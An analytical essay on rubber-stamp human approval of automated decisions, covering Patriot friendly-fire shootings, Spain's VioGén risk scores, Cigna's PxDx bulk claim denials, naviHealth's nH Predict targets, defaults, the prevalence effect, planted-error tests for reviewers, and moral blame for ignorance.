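Petrov is the best example for defenders of a formal power to refuse, because he used that power with very little time to decide. Abraham's sources also include an officer who once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system of his own accord because the number of attacks had dropped. It seemed to him "a serious decision" only in retrospect. So, as Shany and Shereshevsky insist, working at speed does not turn people into machine parts, but a person can apparently make a grave choice without noticing that it is one.

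B.'s account, if accurate, fits well with the view that a rushed approval is not a decision, because he decided only whether a voice was male, not whether the man was a militant. But more time would not have made the reported procedure any more meaningful, and Petrov made a real judgement in minutes.

The evidence best supports the process view, because approvers rarely decided how much time they had. In Gaza, commanders enlarged the target list and dropped the checks. Before the war with Iran, officials dismissed the staff who might have slowed things down. Blaming the final approver would overlook most of these decisions.

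Lavender is an awkward case for the process view too. The army reportedly did something the view recommends, since it tested the software on a sample and people with authority approved its use. A defender of the army could say that the judging had already happened and that B.'s check was an extra. But the test measured the wrong thing. It measured how often the software was wrong, which by B.'s account everyone then knew was about one time in ten. It did not measure how many of those mistakes the officers would catch, which for men was almost none. Ekelhof's pilot could rely on colleagues who had studied the particular compound, whereas by the sources' account nobody had studied the particular man.

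## Whether defaults decide the outcome

Even if Anna's office gave her twenty minutes per file and access to the tenants' letters, the design of her screen would still favour termination. "Terminate" appears before she has read anything, and she can approve it with one click. To reject it, she has to open a form, choose a ground and write a justification.

A default is what happens if a person does nothing or, in a looser sense, whatever takes the least effort. A veto step always has a default in the strict sense. In an approval step, doing nothing leaves the tenant in his home, but designers can still create a default in the looser sense by making it easier to approve than to refuse.

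### How a default works on an approver

Defaults affect people's choices even on serious questions. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took almost no effort, so effort can't explain much of the difference. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that people may also read a default as a recommendation, or feel that changing it means giving something up.

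The approval screen explicitly presents the default as a recommendation. The recommendation also comes first, and people who start from a suggested answer tend to adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which people monitored gauges with the help of an automated aid. Of 40 participants, 39 made errors by following the aid's wrong directions, although they had contrary evidence and could have checked.

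The extra work of refusing is small in a single case but adds up over many. If Anna needs five seconds to approve and four minutes to reject, ten rejections take forty minutes of a three-hour morning, which even a diligent reviewer would notice.

Many offices also require a written reason only for a refusal. This may be well meant, since a reason lets others check whether the refusal was sensible. Cummings reports a flight-simulator study in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from following the automation and performed better overall. But they had to account for their performance whether or not they agreed with the automation, while Anna has to explain only her refusals. The requirement therefore discourages her from refusing without making her approvals more careful. Her office could instead ask for a sentence on every eviction, but it would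 have to allow time for writing them. Otherwise, she would use the same sentence for all ninety.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how hard it can be to tell what the default was, even after several inquiries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led its study of the operators, counts eleven engagements by American batteries in the campaign in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), so almost one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

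Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to engage, then "launched the missile". In this account, the crew chose to fire rather than failing to press "stop". CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado is more likely to be one of these, since the F/A-18 battery was in automatic mode.

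There is also evidence that the system was in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" in the public summary of its review. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders changed the launchers' settings so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that it had been in that mode before. The public summary doesn't give either battery's mode, and the full report is classified. On balance, the crew that shot down the Tornado probably gave a command to fire, but the published record doesn't settle the question.

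Sources also disagree about how much time the operators had. Cummings writes that they had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and ARI's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* gives a similar figure for the Tornado. FlightGlobal reports just under a minute, with the missile fired when the aircraft was 25 km away. The British figure of about one minute is the best available for this shooting, since the inquiry drew on witness statements and data from the wreck. Cummings was writing about the 2003 shootings together, so ten seconds may be the system's veto window rather than the time the operators had that night.

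### What the Tornado's attackers could see

The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that its own crew didn't know about. The battery also had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

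The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with that wider picture. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

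If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the software's default was to hold fire, and doing nothing would have spared the Tornado. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training can therefore create a default that the software doesn't have. The crew also had a motive to fire, because as far as they knew, they would die if they wrongly held fire. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

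The symbol didn't show how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board compared nine engagements of ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 flights to each engagement. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false missiles, more than the number of real ones. A crew who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the symbol, even if the software was almost always right. But Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that operators had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied".

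### An approval given by mistake

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't shoot until someone made a launcher ready, which in effect added an approval step.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battery reported it to its headquarters, which also took it for a missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database on Central Command's findings. The tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found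 the F/A-18 instead.

The director had approved a shot without knowing it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence by then. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and he seems right about the order itself. The commanders had made a switch for preparing launchers serve as permission to fire, and a second look is of little use to someone who doesn't realise it is the last one before the missile fires.

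The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorised it. This made holding fire the default in practice as well as on paper. It would also have made the batteries too slow against many ballistic missiles, and Hawley writes that it effectively took them out of the fight, but there were no more missiles to engage. Before the change, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. If the threat is real, a default of holding fire can also kill people. An army therefore has to compare how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how often each would happen, before it chooses a default. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack would need a highly automated defence.

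The Navy relied more on people for its similar Aegis system, but it also had a disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET reports that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Cummings puts much of the blame on a display that didn't show how fast the altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out by comparing readings in the middle of a battle. Giving people the final say doesn't prevent a mistake if they can't easily find the information that would reveal it.

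### VioGén: a score that officers may only raise

Spain's VioGén system gives a risk score to police officers who have met the person at risk. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire. In the version used until 2025, the questionnaire had 35 questions, and the software then rated the risk of further violence as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating determined how much protection the police gave her.

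Officers could raise the software's rating but not lower it. That rule protects a woman from an officer who doesn't believe her, but it still relies on the officer to correct the most dangerous mistake, a rating that is too low. Unless the officer raises it, she gets too little protection, whereas a rating that is too high wastes some police time.

Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in the New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, report that police accepted the software's risk score about 95% of the time. One of the women they describe, Lobna Hemid, reported her husband in January 2022 after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The software rated her risk as low, the police accepted this, and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

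The 95% figure doesn't prove that officers rubber-stamped the scores. They filled in the questionnaire themselves, so an officer who was worried about a woman could have raised her score when choosing an answer to an unclear question, and the records would show no override. Many scores may also have been right. To tell whether officers corrected the others, one would need to know how often they raised a score that was too low.

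A judicial review of homicides covered the files of 98 women, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk, according to Satariano and Toll Pifarré. In at least those 55 cases, neither the software nor the officer's chance to overrule it led to a higher rating. This doesn't prove that the software fails, because most women get low ratings, so many deaths would fall in that group even if the ratings were fairly good.

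The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, based *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) on public data and interviews because the interior ministry did not give it access to the system. It found that 45% of cases received the lowest rating, and most of the women it interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. An outside audit with few interviews can't measure how often the software is wrong. But women often answer the questions at a police station soon after an attack, so the score an officer relies on depends partly on how well that conversation went.

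In January 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which dropped the lowest rating, so an active case now starts at "low" or above. This helps women who would have received almost no protection under the old scale, but it does not by itself make an officer more likely to question a "low" rating.

### Judging before the machine does

One possible remedy is to have approvers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they received it before judging.

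Results from professionals are less tidy. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of animals with the help of an AI system. Some had to record a provisional finding before they saw the system's. They agreed with it less often, but this was so whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So committing to an answer first can make people stubborn as well as independent. (It did not make them slower, which removes the objection a busy manager would raise first.)

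*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways to keep people from agreeing with an AI out of habit. Its 199 participants had to choose a substitute for an ingredient in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, though the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. They also liked the designs less, so an office that chooses a design by staff preference may well get the least effective one.

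Judging first also won't help someone who has little information to judge from, like the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation, who could no longer see the picture. Anna would be in the same position if her office hid the word "Terminate" until she had decided, but showed her only a name and a sum. She would be guessing, and it would be sensible to drop her guess if the software's recommendation was different. The office would have to show her the letters before she decided.

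### When explanations increase agreement

Another remedy is to have the software explain its recommendations so that the approver can check the reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage proposals from a health innovation competition. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

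Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than evaluators working alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Explanations increased agreement further. Judged against detailed expert assessments, both groups with AI help did better than the group working alone, so following the AI's recommendations was often a good idea. But the group with explanations chose no better than the group without them, and the explanations may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising proposals.

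A fluent explanation gives a hurried reader a reason to stop checking, and may also give her words to defend her decision later. It can still be worth showing the software's reasons, because one such as "three months of arrears, no contact from tenant" would tell Anna exactly what to check. She could open the letters and see that Mr Haddad had written. Without access to the letters, she couldn't check the reason, and it would only make the recommendation sound better.

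The people making decisions in the experiment had little at stake, and rejecting a proposal does less harm than a decision that takes away someone's home. The task was also quick screening, which does not aim for a careful reading of every proposal. An explanation might work differently for a judge who has a day to study one case.

### The screeners who overrode mistaken scores

Defaults do not always decide the outcome, since hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did not always follow their software's mistakes. These workers, called screeners, take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them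 with what the screeners did.

Screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. They did not catch every mistake, and a wrong score does not necessarily mean a wrong decision, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a child if the screener had chosen differently. But the screeners could tell correct scores from wrong ones to some degree, under real working conditions and without knowing that there was a fault.

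Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If a caller described a toddler alone in a flat all night and the screen showed a 3, a screener had reason to think the score was wrong. For most calls, the tool also gave only a number, with no recommendation to accept or reject. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed workers in the same county and found that the workers used what they knew about a case beyond the model to decide how far to rely on it.

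The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such source. Evaluators at Harvard could read the proposals, but only quickly, and the explanation let them decide without assessing each proposal fully themselves. Anna has only what she happens to know about one tenant's daughter.

VioGén is harder to explain, because Spanish officers also speak to the person at risk, yet they kept nearly every score. One possible reason is that the score is based on that conversation. An officer who has just entered a woman's answers may see the result as a summary of what she told him, whereas a screener in Allegheny knows that the score does not reflect what the caller said. Another is that officers could only raise a score, so any they thought too high would count as kept. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. The police could easily test the first by having some officers write down their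 own estimate of the risk before seeing the software's score.

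## What approval volume and performance targets do to refusal

Unlike the screeners in Allegheny County, who heard a different story on every call, Anna sees ninety files that look alike, and the software is probably right about most of them. Even if her office gave her more time and made rejecting as easy as approving, a long queue of similar files would make a wrong recommendation harder to notice. Her managers can also make it harder for her to act on the errors she does notice if they track how fast she works or how often she agrees with the software.

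### Why people miss errors in a long queue

Attention fades during a dull task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying the work of radar operators, found that people watching for faint, occasional signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour. Breaks and shorter shifts help.

People often miss things that rarely appear, even when they are fresh. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures made to resemble X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily, so they missed more of the rare tools even though these were no better hidden.

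Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct the answer they had just given, and the effect largely disappeared in their fairly simple task. This is a good reason to give approvers an "undo" button. But slips probably don't explain the misses in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

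Reading a tenant's file is not the same as searching a picture, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But if the rates are similar, better software would leave the reviewer with fewer errors to find and make her miss a larger share of them. Suppose she gets 500 recommendations and 10% are wrong. She misses 16% of the 50 errors, so eight get through. If better software is wrong only 1% of the time, she misses 30% of the five errors, so one or two get through on average. The people affected are much better off. But the reviewer now catches one error in every 143 files instead of one in every twelve, and she may reasonably start to doubt that reading them is worthwhile.

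Reviewers then start to approve out of habit rather than judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and keep asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper explains this with a psychological theory that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and don't easily switch to careful reasoning mid-task.

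The habit is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has checked 300 recommendations and found every one sound has good grounds for thinking that fewer than one in a hundred is wrong. Anna's habit has a weaker basis because she knows only that nobody complained to her, and she never learns whether the tenants on her list should have kept their homes.

### Cigna's bulk denials

One of the best-documented cases of bulk approval comes from American health insurance. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks patients' claims against a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses that justify them. If a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for denial, and a doctor employed by Cigna approves that decision by signing the denial.

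In 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined the system using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, without opening the patients' files, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

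At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that rate, or roughly an hour per working day. So the doctors weren't necessarily rushed in the way Anna is, but the procedure didn't include reading anything. At two minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 10,000 hours. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

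The cost of a real review used to protect patients with small claims from denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process because it involves a nurse and a doctor. Many of the tests on the PxDx list cost about the same, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. Signing denials in bulk made them cheaper. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. According to an internal presentation, adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it.

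Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody is refused care, because the review comes after treatment. The patient may still have to pay for the test, however. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna has a point about AI, since matching codes against a list needs no machine learning. But this makes little difference to whether the doctors could refuse, because they can rubber-stamp a list's output as easily as a neural network's.

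The best defence of PxDx comes from the process view. Muney said the list let Cigna identify claims it had a right to deny. If doctors have already worked out which tests suit which illnesses, a second doctor who opens the file of an obvious mismatch may add nothing. That would be reasonable if the list contained everything that mattered, but two former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's sex.

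Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the list could miss. His persistent bone pain led his doctor to suspect a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor reviewed his case individually but upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which a patient having his first test was unlikely to have on record. He then went to an independent reviewer, who found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

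### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company argued that its doctors make the decisions because the PxDx process lets them approve or deny each claim. This is close to the view that a formal power to refuse is enough. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of health plans that promise a decision by a medical director. Hilton quotes him as saying that the plans' plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

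*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) also suggests that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. But in ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm.

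The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually see only a letter with a doctor's name on it, so it's hard for them to know how much review took place before the doctor signed.

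By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning witnesses, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). A similar lawsuit in Connecticut shared those witnesses. On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million Cigna members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027, so a judgment on the facts is probably a long way off.

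Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A scorecard is weaker than a target, but a doctor who stopped to open files would have had a lower count. ProPublica describes nothing on the scorecard that would have given her credit for the mistakes she found.

### How a target puts a price on refusing

The allegations against naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, concern a target for agreeing with the software. NaviHealth manages the care that patients receive after they leave hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. Its tool nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care she will need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping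 patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor advised. (This is a newsletter critical of insurers, and its account of the documents is second-hand.)

A margin of 1% is tiny. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients and the tool predicts 20 days for each, or 1,000 days in all. If the target applies to her total, she has ten days to spare, so one patient who needs eleven more days for an infected wound will put her over unless she sends someone else home early. If the target applies to each patient separately, her margin is less than five hours, and adding a single day exceeds it.

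The coordinator can still formally refuse and recommend the extra days, but each refusal uses up some of the margin her performance target allows. Once that margin is gone, the next refusal may lead to a warning or the loss of her job. She loses the practical option to refuse, even if she has plenty of time and knows exactly what the patient needs. Giving her another hour with each file would not restore it, because she would still have no protection from the penalty.

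Such a target also treats justified and careless refusals the same. A coordinator who adds five days because a patient can't yet climb her own stairs moves as far from the prediction as one who adds five days out of carelessness. Managers have a legitimate reason to watch for differences between staff, since a patient shouldn't get a longer stay just because her coordinator is generous. But they could compare coordinators who handle similar patients, or leave out any case in which the coordinator recorded a medical reason that a colleague accepted. Either method would reveal careless additions without punishing justified ones.

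UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise", that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The court left that question for later. Both sides could be right in a narrow sense, because a doctor might sign every denial without looking at nH Predict while a target determined what the coordinators recommended to her.

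The case began in 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 the court let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

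In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, though not its source code, and on whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered the release of records from November 2017 onwards on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators, which should show whether the 1% target existed and how strictly managers enforced it. The order cites a US Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the allegation, though other changes in the company's policy might also explain the increase.

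On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

Approvers in such a system rarely hear about their mistakes. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so people who call the 90% an error rate go too far. The appeal rate matters more for the approver, because only two of every 1,000 denials would come back. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so its doctors would also have heard nothing more about most of their denials. Errors then seem rarer than they are, and the prevalence effect suggests that approvers will look for them less.

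### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission prompts. The stakes are usually much lower than in an eviction or a denied claim, since many prompts are for steps that a programmer can easily undo. A careful reviewer could easily have a higher approval rate, so the figure does not by itself show rubber-stamping.

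Suppose again that a reviewer gets 500 recommendations, of which five are wrong. The table compares four ways of handling them.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches most errors | 4 of 5 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Rejects four files at random | probably 0 of 5 | probably 4 | 99.2% |
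| Rejects anything doubtful | 5 of 5 | 45 | 90% |

The reviewer who catches four errors out of five is excellent, yet her approval rate is less than one percentage point below that of someone who never reads a file, and identical to that of someone who rejects four files at random. The cautious reviewer, whose override rate would most impress a critic, rejects nine sound recommendations for every wrong one. That may be a reasonable trade-off in Anna's office, where a mistaken rejection delays an eviction and a mistaken approval makes someone lose their home, but it would be a poor one where delay is dangerous.

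An organisation therefore can't fix the problem by demanding more refusals. If Anna's manager told her to reject at least 2% of her cases, she could meet the target on a bad morning by picking two names from the list.

An approval rate is more informative if somebody knows how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time on average, the chance that a batch of 500 decisions contains no errors is less than 1%. A reviewer who approved the whole batch almost certainly let at least one error through. But she may still have studied every file and missed the error, or her screen may not have shown what she needed to catch it.

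Knowing which recommendations reviewers refused is more useful than knowing how many they refused. The Allegheny researchers could examine this once they had worked out the correct scores. Review times can also settle some cases, because no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, regardless of the share of claims she denies.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Organisations can plant some wrong recommendations in a trial, as Anna's city could have done, and keep planting them among the real cases. Most can't rely on a technical fault to reveal which recommendations were wrong. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds the image of a gun or a knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices.

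Planting known errors in the files distinguishes the reviewers in the table. The reviewer who accepts everything will catch none of the errors, the one who rejects files at random will catch almost none, and the excellent one will catch about four in five. The test must also count the sound recommendations each reviewer rejects, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

Five planted errors are too few to judge a reviewer fairly. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has about a 19% chance of catching at least four of the five, which would make her look excellent, and a 3% chance of missing all five. Fifty planted errors spread over several months would give a much better estimate of her catch rate.

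Planting too many errors at once causes a different problem. If the office adds 50 errors to a batch of 500 files that already contains five, errors go from 1% of the files to 10%. Reviewers will then probably do better than on an ordinary day, and the office will overestimate how well they usually do. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding their cases slowly. An office could also use the effect deliberately by planting errors permanently, so that reviewers always expect to find some. Any improvement would then be real, but it might last only as long as the office kept planting errors.

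The office also has to stop a planted recommendation before it takes effect, or the test will lead to a real eviction. The planted errors have to resemble those that matter. Anna needs very little attention to catch a file that recommends eviction for a tenant who owes nothing. A file on a tenant whose housing benefit came late, like Mr Haddad, is a much better test. Since the office can only plant kinds of error that it has thought of, a good result is little evidence that Anna would catch other kinds.

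Even the most careful clerk would miss planted cases like Mr Haddad's without the tenants' letters, so missing them all wouldn't show that Anna was careless. The office could repeat the test with the letters available. If she then caught most of the errors, the problem was that her screen hadn't shown her the letters. If she still missed them, the office would have to look at her workload, her targets and her own diligence. Without the second test, her manager might blame her for errors she had no way to catch.

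A similar test could measure the effect of a target like the one alleged at naviHealth. The company could give the file of a patient who plainly needs a longer stay to two groups of coordinators, one with plenty of margin left and one with almost none. If the second group recommended fewer extra days, the target would be influencing their medical advice.

### Measuring whether review gets worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an automated system gradually wears down the skills that oversight needs, which is a stronger claim than that people get tired of clicking. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that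 code was correct if it passed its tests.

Careless approvals may also affect the software, because developers can use people's responses to train later versions. If users approve a bad action because they have stopped reading, the developer may unintentionally train the system to repeat it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop. An insurer or a housing office that trained its software on its own staff's approvals would run the same risk.

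Much of the evidence on coding agents in their position paper comes from self-reports and early studies. Shortcuts also don't prove that review is getting worse, since skilled people in every trade take shortcuts that work. Showing a decline would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly. Falling review times aren't enough, because a clerk who has learned where to look will also get faster.

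Review can also fail when groups of interacting AI agents produce more decisions than even a fresh and skilled overseer could follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report on such groups that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, mentions oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

Planted errors would help tell these problems apart if the organisation recorded when each one appeared. If Anna catches fewer at 11:30 than at 9:30, she is probably tired. If she catches fewer whenever the queue speeds up, even early in the morning, she has more work than she can handle. A slow decline over many months, at every hour and with no change in queue speed, would suggest she is losing the skill, though she may also have grown bored with the job or stopped caring.

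Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, adding pauses at important points and helping them maintain their skills. Rotation and pauses should help a tired clerk, but an overloaded clerk needs fewer files. Rotation, pauses and fewer files would do little for a coordinator who has already noticed that her patient needs another week and knows she will be penalized for recommending it.

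## What an approver must know to be to blame

That coordinator at least knows what her patient needs, whereas Anna doesn't know why Mr Haddad fell behind on his rent. People often accept "I didn't know" as an excuse, but not from someone who could easily have found out.

Philosophers usually say blame depends on both control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A penalty for refusing to approve mainly affects an approver's control, while Anna's screen affects what she knows.

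### When ignorance is an excuse

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance excuses a wrong unless the person is to blame for being ignorant. This excuses more people than one might expect. Suppose a clerk could have opened Mr Haddad's letter and didn't. On their view, she is to blame for the eviction only if she is to blame for not opening the letter. If she didn't know she ought to open it, she must also be to blame for not knowing that. She is to blame only if we can trace her ignorance back to something she did while believing it was wrong, such as skipping a training session that she thought she ought to attend.

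If there was no such moment, she has an excuse for everything that followed. Zimmerman concludes that people deserve blame less often than we suppose. Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone deserves it, because we seldom know what they believed when they made the earlier choice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports Rosen's argument that someone who believes an act is wrong can't excuse it by saying she didn't *know* it was wrong. A clerk who approves an eviction she is convinced is unjust is to blame, even if she couldn't have defended her conviction to her manager.

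Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, uses "volitionism" for the view that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware of a duty to find out. On the rival view, attributionism, people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A volitionist excuses a clerk who has never wondered whether tenants write letters, but an attributionist blames her if she never wondered because she doesn't care what happens to them.

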